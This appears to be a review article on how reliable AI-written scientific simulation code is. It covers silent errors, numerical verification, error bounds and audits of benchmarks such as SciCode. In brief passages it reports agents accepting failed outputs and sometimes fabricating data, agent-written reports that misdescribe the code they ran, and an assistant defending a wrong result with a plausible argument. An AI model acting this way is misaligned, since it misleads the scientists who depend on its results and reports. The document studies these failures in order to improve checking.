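# How reliable is scientific code written by AI? Blinded tasks, independent experts and the limits of testing

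## How language models do scientific computing, and what counts as a correct result

Scientific computing means using computer programs to answer scientific questions, either by simulating a system from equations (the motion of atoms in a liquid, say) or by analysing measured data. For most of its history, people wrote these programs. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can now write them because code is text. Many also run the code and describe the result, so a scientist can type a question in plain language and get back a number, a plot and a few paragraphs of interpretation.

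Checking whether the number is right takes separate work, which has not become easier as quickly as producing the number has. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap for automated research, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) argue that checking candidate discoveries, rather than producing them, is now the hard part and holds the field back.

### From a question to a conclusion

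One question in battery research is how fast lithium ions spread through a liquid electrolyte, which chemists call the diffusivity. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system that takes such a question and the structure of a solvent molecule, then calculates and reports a value.

The system first has to turn the request into a mathematical model. Here the atoms follow Newton's equations, and a machine-learned approximation supplies the forces between them. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) splits a complete specification into six parts: the region of space, the governing equations, the conditions at the boundary, the starting state, the quantity to compute and the accuracy required. Few people state all six in a plain-language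 question, so the system fills in the rest, and a wrong guess affects every later step. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a newcomer who built a simulation of graphene growth with AI assistants. One assistant set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45, and nobody noticed the error until 13 prompts later.

Paimon then turns the model into scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used program for simulating atoms. To calculate a diffusivity, the script has to record how far the ions move after subtracting any drift of the liquid as a whole. The LAMMPS option that looks right for this subtracts only the drift of the selected atoms. When Park and colleagues tested the simplest version of their script-writing agent, 99 of 100 scripts failed. All the failing scripts had correct syntax but misused that option.

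When the code runs, the simulation advances in tiny time steps. Park and colleagues use the size of these steps to show how the effect of an error can vary. Suppose the scientist asked for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). A script that uses 1 femtosecond wastes computer time but gives a valid answer, which they call a benign error. With 3 femtoseconds, the run finishes but the physics is wrong, which they call a silent error. With 10, the simulation crashes, which they call a loud error.

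The output still needs analysis. Midway through the procedure, an agent has to find the moment in one simulation when the density was closest to its average, because the final simulation starts from there. The agent sometimes misread the layout of the log file and picked the wrong moment. The last step is to plot the ions' mean squared displacement against time and draw a conclusion. For ordinary diffusion in three dimensions, the plot approaches a straight line of slope 6*D*, where *D* is the diffusivity. Paimon's instructions call for a longer simulation if a straight line fits badly. In four of 30 complete runs, the fit fell slightly short and the system reported a value anyway. Three of those reports included a warning about the fit. Park and colleagues count only the fourth as a silent error, because without a warning its user had no way of knowing about the problem.

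They found no errors in 22 of the 30 runs and benign errors in 4. The other 4 had errors that mattered, all of them silent, meaning the user could not see them. No run had loud errors.

### Writing code once, and running and revising it

A language model can write a script, but an agent, which is a language model connected to tools, can also run the code, read the output and revise its work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, does not count a system as an autonomous agent if a human chooses every action.

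The software around the model, which gives it tools, limits and rules for submitting work, is the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from one of the large AI companies, points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together. The difference can be large. Park and colleagues put all of Paimon's expert knowledge, tools and prompts into one agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model that Paimon also used. Of 30 runs, 12 ended in silent errors, against Paimon's 4. (They add that a better-designed single agent might do better than theirs did.)

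Running the code helps most with errors that produce a message. Chakroborti, Ding and Wan (2025), in *Toward Automated and Trustworthy Scientific Analysis and Visualization with LLM-Generated Code*, sorted scripts into those that run and are correct, those that run but are incorrect, and those that fail to run. Their repair loop sends the error message back to the model, which writes a new version. A script that runs but gives a wrong answer produces no error message, so it never enters the loop. The loop can also turn a script that fails to run into one that runs but is wrong, which is arguably worse for the user.

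*PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, found that agents almost never traced an odd output back to its cause. In one electrodynamics task, the scripts ran to completion but produced no output. Agents typically accepted the results of such failures as valid, and in the worst cases they made up data.

### Silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong result with no error message or warning. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with MOOSE, an open-source simulation program whose input file lists the terms of the equations, the boundary conditions and the material properties. They assembled 220 plain-language requests, each with an input file written by an expert, and had language models write their own files. Depending on the model, between 41% and 60% of the files that ran encoded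 a different problem from the one requested. The share was 68% for the newer GPT-6 Sol. These models had a single call each and no extended reasoning, so the figures do not directly apply to an agent that has time to check its work.

The mismatches usually changed the answer. Song and colleagues solved a subset of the problems and compared the answers with the expert's. Of 63 mismatched files, 56 gave an answer more than 1% off, as did 6 of the 48 files that passed every check. The median error among the mismatched files was 1.93 times the size of the right answer.

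They also show five wrong versions of one problem, in which a substance diffuses around a cavity. One version lets the cavity wall absorb the substance, although the request specified a sealed wall. Another leaves out the source. All five converge and produce smooth, plausible pictures.

Why do the pictures help so little? A sign is evidence for a result only so far as it turns up more often with right results than with wrong ones. In terms of odds:

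odds(right, given a tidy plot) = odds(right) × P(tidy plot | right) / P(tidy plot | wrong)

Plotting software draws a tidy picture of almost any converged solution, so correct and incorrect results are both very likely to look plausible. A plausible plot therefore barely changes the odds that the result is correct. Inspecting plots can still catch some errors. A negative concentration would expose an error at once, and a specialist will notice more than a newcomer.

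Asking a system to explain its answer can also make the answer more convincing without adding evidence. In the graphene case, Chiang and He report a model in which the surface filled up roughly 200 times too fast, partly because a term was missing from the equations. Through three revisions, the assistant justified this result with an argument from the Damköhler number, a real and relevant quantity that compares the speed of a reaction with the speed of transport. The case involves one researcher and one simulation, so it cannot show how often this happens.

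### Four questions about one result

"Is it right?" bundles together several questions that need different evidence. Does the code run? The computer settles that one.

Engineers use the term verification for checking whether code solves the stated equations. Part of this concerns numerical accuracy. The exact solution is usually unknown, so analysts commonly repeat the calculation on finer grids or with smaller time steps and use the changes to estimate how far the answer may be from the exact one, as *VVUQ Intro Module Part 2 Verification* (2025), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), explains. Refinement will not expose a wrong equation, because the calculation will still converge to the exact solution of the wrong problem. This gap was easier to overlook when scientists typed in their own equations. When a language model writes the code, somebody has to check that the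 code contains the equations the scientist stated. Song and colleagues built a tool that does this by reading the terms back from the input file, without running a simulation.

Validation tests whether the equations describe the world, and it requires measurements. A flawless Paimon run gives the diffusivity that lithium ions would have under the model's approximate forces. Park and colleagues compared their values with those in the article whose procedure Paimon followed. Agreement supports the claim that Paimon carried out the procedure, but it doesn't show how well the procedure predicts diffusivity in a real electrolyte.

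The report an AI agent writes does not always match the code it ran. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited 96 agent-written reports along with their code and found that the two disagreed in 28 cases. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 cases, but in 8 of those the report was wrong about how the numbers were produced. All 96 reports came from one research system, and Shen and colleagues excluded another 92 projects because data, code or reports were missing. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, examined 75 AI-written papers from five systems. For four of the systems, the description of the method matched the code in only 20% to 80% of papers. The fifth system, which did best, was their own, and language models did the judging, so the ranking deserves some caution.

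### The answer to compare against

Testers score a numerical result by comparing it with a reference solution, which is an answer obtained independently of the system under test. The tolerance is the largest error at which the result still counts as correct. Song and colleagues measure the error as ‖*u* − *u*_ref‖ / ‖*u*_ref‖, the size of the difference between the two solutions divided by the size of the reference, and set the tolerance at 1%. The exact tolerance hardly matters in their data, because the files that passed every check had a median error of about 0.004% and the mismatched files were off by more than 100%.

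It matters more in the battery example. In one version of Paimon, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed it but still reported a diffusivity within a factor of two of the reference. A tester who checked only that final number, and allowed a factor of two, would have passed them all.

An expert baseline is the result a specialist gets on the same task using standard tools, and sometimes also the time they take. It shows what a competent person can achieve, which may be well short of the true answer. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, recruited 24 specialists. At least two attempted each task, with the same computing power, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. The best attempt became the baseline, which made it harder to match than a typical expert's result. Details like these change what "matches an expert" means. *STREAM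 (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had and any important differences between their test and the AI's.

These checks work only if the methods' errors are independent. If two methods each go wrong 40% of the time for unrelated reasons, both go wrong in 16% of cases, and they mislead only if they also give the same wrong answer. If they share their errors, both go wrong in 40% of cases and they always agree. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) therefore ranks solving the problem by a genuinely different method as the best check and asking the same model again as the weakest. For example, comparing a hundred of the LAMMPS scripts would have shown nearly all of them using the wrong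 option.

Repairing a file against a reference that contains the model's own misunderstanding can make the file worse. Song and colleagues let models repair their files using a comparison with the model's own interpretation of the request. GPT-5.4 mini's repairs made the file worse in 35 cases. In 28 of these, the comparison had flagged a conflict with the model's interpretation, and the model introduced new departures from the expert's specification while removing that conflict.

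Experts also need to be independent, meaning that they have no stake in the system and played no part in building it. Yang, for instance, tested a simulation system on 72 problems from outside scientists. Experts still make mistakes. Song and colleagues had to correct 38 terms in 34 of their 220 reference files. Park and colleagues cite a comparison in which researchers ran the same molecular simulation task and got results that differed by more than chance would explain, because they chose different procedures. Anthropic defines a good test task as one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict, but many real research questions would not meet that requirement.

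### Who must not know what

Blinding means withholding information that could bias a test, and the word alone leaves open who lacked the information.

Developers who see the tasks beforehand can tune their system to them, perhaps without meaning to. Evaluators can guard against this by having outsiders choose the tasks and by keeping the tasks from the developers until the system is final.

The system being tested must not see the answers. Song and colleagues kept the expert files out of the prompts when they measured how often the models went wrong. Keeping answers out of the training data is harder, because models trained after a benchmark becomes public may have learned from it.

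Finally, graders may mark differently if they know whether a person or a machine did the work. This matters a good deal when a scientist judges whether a report's argument holds up, but hardly at all when a program compares two numbers.

### Kinds of evidence

*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, sets out four ways to evaluate AI research assistants: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, controlled experiments on research tasks, and observation of scientists at work. Most of the evidence on scientific code comes from the more practical kinds of evaluation.

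Benchmarks with hidden answers measure how often a system gets known problems right, and anyone can repeat them easily. A trial on tasks from outside scientists tests whether that success extends to problems the developers did not pick. Open research questions have no single answer to hide, so scientists set conditions in advance that good work must meet, and graders check the work against them. Many-analyst studies, in which separate human teams answer one question from the same data, measure how much experts disagree, which limits how precisely anyone can grade a machine against them. Tests with planted errors measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. Reports from everyday use reveal failures that no test designer thought of, but they give no error rate because nobody can count the failures that went unnoticed.

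## Why a program can run, look right and be wrong

Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies approximate calculation, gives exact conditions under which a simulation approaches the right answer to the equations in its code. A program can meet all of these conditions and still solve a different problem from the one the scientist posed, and several standard checks will not reveal the difference.

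### Four properties of a calculation

A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the data cause only small changes in that solution. Working out yesterday's temperatures in a metal bar from today's is not well-posed. Heat flow smooths out fine variations in temperature, so calculating backwards in time magnifies them, and a measurement error too small to notice can make the answer badly wrong.

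A method is stable if it keeps the errors of one step from growing out of control in later steps. An error that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step fades, but one that is multiplied by 1.4 soon becomes much larger than the solution.

Convergence means that the computed answer approaches the exact solution of the equations the program solves as the grid and time steps get finer, much as the perimeter of a polygon drawn inside a circle approaches the circle's circumference as the number of sides grows.

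A stiff problem contains very fast changes that die out almost at once but still force a simple method to take tiny steps long afterwards. For example, the solution of *y*′ = −1000(*y* − cos *t*) soon follows cos *t*, which steps of 0.01 could trace easily. But with steps of that size, Euler's explicit method, which extends the current slope in a straight line, multiplies any departure from that curve by 1 − 1000 × 0.01 = −9 at every step. Departures shrink only if the steps are below 0.002.

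Programmers usually handle stiffness with implicit methods, which solve an equation for the next state instead of extrapolating to it. Many of these methods stay stable at any step size, so a step that is too long can make the answer inaccurate without causing visible instability.

For linear problems, Lax's equivalence theorem connects these ideas. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, states it for a well-posed problem that starts from known initial values. If the scheme is consistent, meaning that its equations approach the original ones as the steps shrink, then it converges if and only if it is stable. The theorem applies to whatever equations the code contains, so AI-written code can meet these conditions and still converge to the solution of the wrong equations.

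### An error that shows and an error that does not

Take a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at temperature zero. Its temperature *u* follows the heat equation:

u_t = a u_xx

Here u_t is the rate at which the temperature changes, u_xx is the curvature of the temperature profile and *a* is the diffusivity. The simplest method, the explicit scheme, uses points a distance Δx apart and time steps of length Δt. It computes each new value from the old values at that point and its two neighbours:

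new u_i = u_i + r (u_(i−1) − 2u_i + u_(i+1)), where r = a Δt/Δx²

The fastest-varying pattern that fits on the grid is a zigzag, with values alternating between +1 and −1. Where the value is +1, the bracket equals −1 − 2 − 1 = −4, so one step turns +1 into 1 − 4*r*. With *r* = 0.6 this is −1.4. The zigzag flips sign and grows by 40% at every step, so it is more than 800 times larger after 20 steps. To keep it from growing, *r* must be at most 0.5.

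Even an unstable scheme can look fine in a short run on a coarse grid. If the starting temperatures contain no zigzag, the computer's rounding still introduces one with a size of about 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose the rod starts with the profile sin(π*x*), *a* is 1 and the simulation runs to *t* = 0.1. On a grid of 50 intervals, that takes 417 steps, and the zigzag grows past 10⁴⁰. On a grid of 20 intervals, it takes only 67 steps, so the zigzag is still smaller than one part in a million and the answer is within 1% of the right one.

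Even with a safe time step, the code will give the wrong answer if it halves *a* by mistake. This is an easy mistake to make because textbooks on random motion write the same equation with a factor of one half. The exact solution, e^(−aπ²t) sin(πx), is a single hump that sinks without changing shape. With *a* = 1, the peak at *t* = 0.1 should be 0.37 of its initial height, but the faulty code gives 0.61, which is 64% too high.

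The table shows the peak at *t* = 0.1 on three grids, with Δt = 0.4Δx² throughout.

| Grid spacing | Correct code | Code that halves *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36841 | 0.61000 |
| 0.05 | 0.37165 | 0.61037 |
| 0.025 | 0.37244 | 0.61047 |
| Exact solution of the equation in the code | 0.37271 | 0.61050 |

In both columns, the gap between answers on successive grids shrinks about fourfold. This is the expected rate, because Roy derives leading errors for this scheme that are proportional to Δt and to Δx², and here each halving of Δx cuts Δt to a quarter. The faulty code even looks slightly better than the correct one, since its successive answers are about nine times closer together. Richardson extrapolation, a common way to estimate error from such a series, puts the error of the faulty code's finest run at 0.005%. That estimate is right for the equation in the code, u_t = 0.5 u_xx, but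 it doesn't measure the error relative to the equation in the request.

### What the standard checks compare

The faulty code passes any check that doesn't depend on *a* or that takes the value of *a* from the code. It fails a check that uses *a* = 1, as the original request specified.

| Check | Result for the faulty code |
|---|---|
| Profile is smooth, symmetric and never negative | Passes |
| Time step is within the stability limit | Passes |
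| Answers converge at the expected rate on three grids | Passes |
| Residual, using the code's own equation | Passes |
| Total heat stays constant in a rod with insulated ends | Passes |
| Known steady temperature between a hot end and a cold end | Passes |
| Residual, computed separately with *a* = 1 | Fails |
| Known solution e^(−π²t) sin(πx) | Fails |
| Manufactured solution, derived with *a* = 1 | Fails |

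A residual is what remains after substituting the computed solution back into the equation. If the check uses the code's own discretised equation, the residual will be close to zero however wrong that equation is. The size of a residual also means little on its own, because multiplying an equation by 1,000 multiplies the residual by 1,000 and leaves the solution unchanged. *Gravitational Collapse and Black Hole Formation in a Braneworld* (2015) therefore uses an independent residual, from a different discretisation of the equation, and checks how fast it falls as the grid gets finer. *Multi-band light curves from eccentric accreting supermassive black hole binaries* (2021) describes an independent residual for which the researchers wrote the evaluator separately from the simulation code, so that it would not inherit the code's bugs. In the heat example, an independent residual with *a* =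 1 stays at about 3 at the peak on every grid, instead of falling fourfold with each refinement.

Conservation checks test whether a total such as heat or mass changes only by what enters or leaves, so they are good at finding unexplained losses. But if the ends are insulated, total heat stays constant for every value of *a*, and the check can't detect a wrong one. If heat can escape through the ends, the check catches the error only if it calculates the outflow with the right *a*. Passing a check at one stage also may not ensure that the next stage is correct. *Re4* (2025), which examines how an AI agent writes and repairs solvers, notes that in fluid simulations an accurate solution of the pressure equation does not guarantee that the final velocities conserve volume.

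Convergence studies can reveal grids that are too coarse and bugs that change the expected rate of convergence. When the exact answer is unknown, these studies compare runs on different grids only with one another, so they don't reveal that the code is solving the wrong equation. *An Operator-Based Local Discontinuous Galerkin Method Compatible With the BSSN Formulation* (2016), a paper on solving Einstein's equations, calls such agreement between runs self-convergence.

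The difference between results on two grids can also be larger or smaller than the error. In Roy's example, a 5% difference corresponds to an estimated error of 0.71% for a third-order method with a twofold refinement, but 9.1% for a first-order method with a 1.5-fold refinement. Similarly, if each pass of an iterative solver removes a thousandth of the remaining error, stopping when the answer changes by only 0.0001 leaves an error of about 0.1.

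Comparing a program's output with a known analytical solution can catch a wrong equation, because the solution comes from outside the code. But complicated equations usually have such solutions only in simplified cases, where some terms may be zero. Roy gives the example of Couette flow, the flow between two parallel plates when one of them moves. The velocity rises in a straight line from one plate to the other, so the diffusion term, which is a second derivative, is zero. A code could have the wrong viscosity and still match the formula. The steady temperature between a hot end and a cold end also follows a straight line, which is why the faulty heat code passes that test.

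Manufactured solutions avoid this problem by working backwards. The tester picks a formula in which no term vanishes, then adds to the equation the source term that makes the formula an exact solution. For *u* = e^(−t) sin(πx) and *a* = 1, the source is (π² − 1) e^(−t) sin(πx). The code must then reproduce the formula, with an error that shrinks at the expected rate. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, argues that the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects this rate. The rate matters because some bugs only slow the convergence. In *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020), researchers deliberately put four errors into a code. With one of them, the answers still converged, and only the slower rate revealed the bug.

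This is the strongest standard test of code, but Roy notes that it relies on smooth solutions, so shock waves and sharp material boundaries are hard to test. It also tests the code and not a particular run, so the code will pass even if the halved *a* is in the input file for the real problem.

A test can also share the code's mistake, which matters more when one language model writes both. If the model wrongly halves *a* in the code, it will derive the source term with the same mistake and find perfect agreement. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) found shared errors of this kind in 28.5% of 249 failed agent runs. A second program written for comparison can repeat the mistake too. In *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf accept that comparing codes can help with verification, but would run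 better checks first. They call it "improper and dangerous" as a method of validation.

### The simulability class

Yang tries to define which problems an automated system can solve with guaranteed accuracy. A problem belongs to what Yang calls the simulability class if it meets four conditions:

1. Finite specification: a finite text can state all six parts of the problem, from the region of space to the accuracy required.
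2. Stability: the problem is well-posed, with a computable limit on how strongly the solution responds to changes in the data. (Despite the name, this condition is about the problem and not the method.)
3. Approximability: some method converges to the solution, at a computable rate.
4. Certifiability: a computation that finishes can produce an error bound, a number that the error certainly does not exceed, and this number is within the tolerance.

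For problems in the class, Yang divides the calculation into steps and adds up their errors:

total error ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + … + L_N ε_N

Here ε_k is the error that step *k* introduces, and L_k is the largest factor by which the later steps together can magnify it. In the explicit heat scheme with *r* at or below 0.5, no step magnifies the largest error on the grid, so every L_k can be set to 1. If each of 100 steps then adds an error of at most a millionth, the total error is at most a ten-thousandth. With *r* = 0.6, each step can magnify an error by a factor of 1.4, so in a run of 20 steps the error from step 1 can grow almost 600-fold.

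The formula can also be used in reverse to choose the grid for each step. To meet a tolerance ε, Yang allows step *k* an error of ε/(N L_k) and makes that step's grid fine enough to stay within it. This is difficult because it requires numerical values for the magnification L_k and for the error on a given grid.

### Computing an answer without knowing its error

Theory often guarantees that the error is at most C*h*^*p*, where *h* is the grid spacing, C is a constant and *p* is determined by the choice of method. If *p* is 2, halving *h* divides this bound by four, but without knowing C, nobody can tell whether the bound is 0.001 or 1,000. Roy says that C is challenging to find and, for complex problems, can be so large that the bound is useless.

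Roy distinguishes an estimate (the error is probably about 5%) from a band (it is within 8% with 95% confidence) and a bound (it is guaranteed to be within 8%). Only a bound satisfies Yang's fourth condition, but scientists usually settle for an estimate. Richardson extrapolation gives an estimate, and the true error is as likely to be larger as smaller. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor, commonly 1.25 or 3, turns it into a band. If the grids are too coarse for the error to shrink at the expected rate as they are refined, no safety factor is sure to be large enough.

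Some problems have a more fundamental obstacle than a constant that is hard to find. *The foundations of spectral computations via the Solvability Complexity Index hierarchy* (2019) gives the simple example of finding the spectrum of an infinite diagonal matrix. The spectrum is essentially the set of numbers on the diagonal. If the entries are bounded, a program can collect them one by one and approach the full set. But even if the first million entries all lie between 0 and 1, the next could be 7, so the program can never put a limit on how far its current answer is from the complete one, even though it converges.

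### Near a bifurcation

A bifurcation is a point where the number or character of a problem's solutions changes. For example, the equation *x*² = *s* has two real solutions, √*s* and −√*s*, when *s* is positive. They merge at *s* = 0, and there are none when *s* is negative.

On the positive branch, errors in *s* are magnified by d*x*/d*s* = 1/(2√*s*), which is 5 at *s* = 0.01 and 50 at *s* = 0.0001. An error of 0.00001 in *s* therefore changes *x* by about 0.00005 when *s* is 0.01, and by about 0.0005, or 5% of its value, when *s* is 0.0001. As *s* approaches zero, the magnification factor grows without limit, and so does Yang's bound.

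Part of this problem comes from how the bound measures sensitivity. The square roots of two numbers never differ by more than the square root of the difference between the numbers, so an error of 0.00001 in *s* cannot move *x* by more than about 0.0032, even next to zero. A bound built on that fact would stay finite, but it still would not determine which branch is right, because both 0.01 and −0.01 solve *x*² = 0.0001 with a residual of zero.

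Some engineering equations have several solutions, and a solver can return the wrong one. A column under too much load can bow to the left or the right. A perfectly straight column also satisfies the equations, but the slightest push would make it buckle. A solver that starts from a symmetric guess can return the straight column with a tiny residual and a clean plot. Yang reports that the system's checks missed a buckling problem like this and a fluid flow problem in which the solver followed the wrong branch of solutions.

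### Does the class add anything to the older theory?

Yang says that the error bound contains no new mathematics, but claims that it is new to treat certifying an answer's error as a separate requirement from approximating the answer. Mathematicians had already drawn that distinction. *Computing Spectra* (2015) proves theorems about when error control is impossible, and *Computing Spectral Measures and Spectral Types* (2019) defines separate classes for problems that one limiting process can solve with error control and without it. *The foundations of spectral computations via the Solvability Complexity Index hierarchy* adds that the class with error control matches Turing's original definition of computability, so a problem whose error nobody can certify is not computable in Turing's sense. Yang uses "computable" more loosely, to mean that some method approaches the answer.

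Some of the formal statements also need correcting. Yang claims that every valid specification file defines a problem in the class, but a file counts as valid if its six sections have entries, including a numerical tolerance and a mathematical expression. A file that describes heat flow backwards in time would be valid even though that problem is not well-posed.

Yang's error formula obtains the magnification factor by multiplying the factors of all later steps, which works for a chain of steps but can fail when the calculation branches. Suppose one step produces a number, two steps each take a tenth of it, and a final step adds the results. An error in the original number is 0.2 times as large in the output, but Yang's product is at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.02, which is at least ten times too small. Adding the contributions along each route would fix this.

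Yang's paper also treats stiffness loosely. Its combustion example follows 53 chemical species whose fastest and slowest changes differ in speed by a factor of about 10¹⁰, and the paper says that explicit Euler does not converge on such systems. It does converge, but only with steps so small that the calculation becomes impractical. The third condition covers whether a convergent method exists, but not whether it is practical to run.

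The four conditions are still a reasonable checklist. They put well-known requirements in a sensible order, and an automatic checker can test for many violations before any code runs. It takes experiments, such as Yang's 72-task trial, to measure how many wrong answers this prevents.

The conditions also take the specification as given. If the specification contains *a* = 0.5, the heat problem is still well-posed, a stable method still converges, and a system could correctly certify 0.6105 as the peak height to four decimal places. Yang acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if a language model has translated the scientist's request correctly and the checker has verified the conditions correctly. Yang supports both assumptions with test results, not a proof.

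## Benchmarks with hidden reference answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. For each task in a scientific code benchmark, a scientist usually describes a calculation in detail, writes a program that performs it and chooses some inputs. The model gets only the description and writes its own program. Scoring software then runs that program on the chosen inputs and checks whether its output matches the scientist's within a tolerance.

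Because the expected numbers come from outside the model's code, this comparison catches errors that many other checks miss. The heat-flow program with the halved diffusivity, for example, would fail. But if the scientist's answer is wrong, or if the description leaves open a choice that affects the output, the scoring software will reject correct programs.

### SciCode and its faulty answers

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 research problems from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science, split into 338 steps. Each step builds on the earlier ones, and a model solves a problem only if every step passes. When given no background notes from the scientists, the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 4.6% of the problems.

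The scores in later news about SciCode are usually much higher, partly because they measure the share of steps passed rather than whole problems solved. They come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and Epoch AI, a research group that republishes them, explains what they measure. A model that passes 90% of steps could still fail many whole problems. If a problem has five steps and the failures are independent, the chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

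By July 2026 the leading models had similar scores. Claude Fable 5 solved 60% of steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 solved 59%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56%, the same as the model it replaced. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) suspected that defects in the benchmark explained the apparent stall in progress. They checked all 65 problems used for scoring (the other 15 have public answers) and found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause a correct solution to fail.

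Some reference answers were wrong. One formula for rotations had a −2 where it needed a +2. Some tolerances were as tight as one part in 10¹⁵, so close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic that harmless rounding could make a correct program fail the test. A simulation of a helium atom depended on one particular sequence of random numbers, although any good sequence gives nearly the same energy.

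The largest group, 77 defects, came from conventions left out of the description. One task requires a QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of two others, Q and R. Multiplying Q's final column and R's bottom-right entry by −1 leaves the product unchanged, so both versions are correct, but only one passed. Hu and colleagues judge that 150 of the 192 harmful defects take specialist knowledge to spot.

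They dropped one problem that had no unique answer, repaired the rest and ran 12 models on both versions. On the original, the models passed 45% to 60% of steps and solved 9% to 27% of whole problems. On the corrected version, they passed 84% to 98% of steps and solved 69% to 92% of whole problems. Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most problems on the original version but came sixth on the corrected one.

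People making repairs like these may gradually fit the tests to the models' answers. Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves, and most scores come from single runs. However, they published a record of every change and made eight weak tests stricter. The improvement is also probably too large for generous grading to explain all of it. Flaws in the experts' answers caused a good part of the models' apparent weakness.

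Models still make errors on the corrected benchmark. Of the models that Hu and colleagues tested without the background notes, the three strongest passed 80% to 83% of steps and solved 52% to 66% of problems. One problem gives an unusual form of its equations, and all three models replaced it with the textbook form. Code with this kind of error can still converge to a plausible-looking answer, even though it solves the wrong problem.

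In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised its time limit for SciCode programs from 60 to 300 seconds because some correct programs had failed only for being slow. In October it dropped SciCode from its main index and added Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that agents carry out in a terminal.

### Newer sets and a human baseline

*MMSciCode* (Xia, Yang et al., 2026) took 624 functions from the code behind 285 published papers and asked models to rewrite them. Six specialists also attempted five problems each. They solved 60.0% without outside material and 86.7%, or 26 of the 30, with textbooks and the internet. On the full set, GPT-5.4 solved 59.9% without an agent harness, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 88.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

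Xia and colleagues' conclusion that the agents still fall behind people holds only for a third condition, in which the specialists corrected their mistakes with the reference answers in front of them and reached 93.3%. With 30 problems, the open-book score has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is too imprecise to show whether the specialists or the agent did better. Two of the 30 solutions still failed when the specialists could see the answers, which raises some doubt about those tests.

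Other benchmarks take their tasks and tests from different sources. *AInsteinBench* (2025) uses changes that maintainers made to six widely used scientific programs and checks an agent's version with tests from those projects. In *SciCodePile*, Sun, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tests for 200 tasks and then reviewed them by hand. Their best model passed 12.3% of tasks on one attempt and 15.5% when any of five attempts could count. Scores that low may mean that the tasks are very hard or, given the SciCode audit, that the tests require something the descriptions leave out. The small gain from extra attempts fits both explanations.

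### Seventeen finite element tasks

Engineers use the finite element method to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The method divides an object into small pieces, uses simple formulas to describe how each piece deforms, and combines the formulas into one large system of equations. Hamdi and colleagues wrote 17 finite element tasks in a follow-up to *FEM-Bench* (2025), whose tasks were introductory. The new tasks cover metal that stays bent after the load is gone, surfaces that pull apart, thin plates, rubber-like materials and vibrating solids.

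The study ran 15 models five times on each task. In the first part, a model had to write the program in one response and could not run it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 74 correct programs out of 85 (87.1%). GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 82.4%, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 32.9%.

With so few tasks, a score depends heavily on which ones are in the set. The 17 tasks cover 11 problems, because some problems appear two or three times with different amounts of ready-made code. Eight of Fable's 11 failures came from two tasks that involve the Specht triangle, an element for thin plates. In one, Fable had to write the element's shape functions, the formulas that describe bending inside the triangle, and it got them right in two of five trials. In the other, it had to write a complete plate program with no code supplied, and it failed all five trials. When the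 prompt supplied the shape functions, Fable solved the plate problem in all ten trials. Without those two tasks, its average would have been 96%.

Across all 15 models, only 4 of 75 attempts at the shape functions matched the reference answer, two by Fable and two by Gemini 4 Argon. These matches show that a model can at least reach the answer from the description, even though such a low success rate might again suggest a bad reference answer.

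In the second part of the study, the models wrote tests. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected the faulty programs that Hamdi and colleagues had prepared for it. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 82.6%, compared with 49.9% for Fable.

Fable's scores varied widely around its average, with 100% on six tasks and 0% on five. One of its perfect scores was for testing the Specht shape functions, which it usually got wrong when it wrote them itself. Shape functions have to satisfy known conditions at the corners of the triangle, and checking those conditions is probably easier than deriving formulas that meet them. The models could not run their tests before submitting them, and the faulty programs were chosen in advance, so the scores don't directly measure how well an agent finds its own mistakes.

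### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Five trials per task also make it possible to measure consistency. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and Pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* trials on a task, the estimates are:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*, and it is zero if *k* is larger than *n*.

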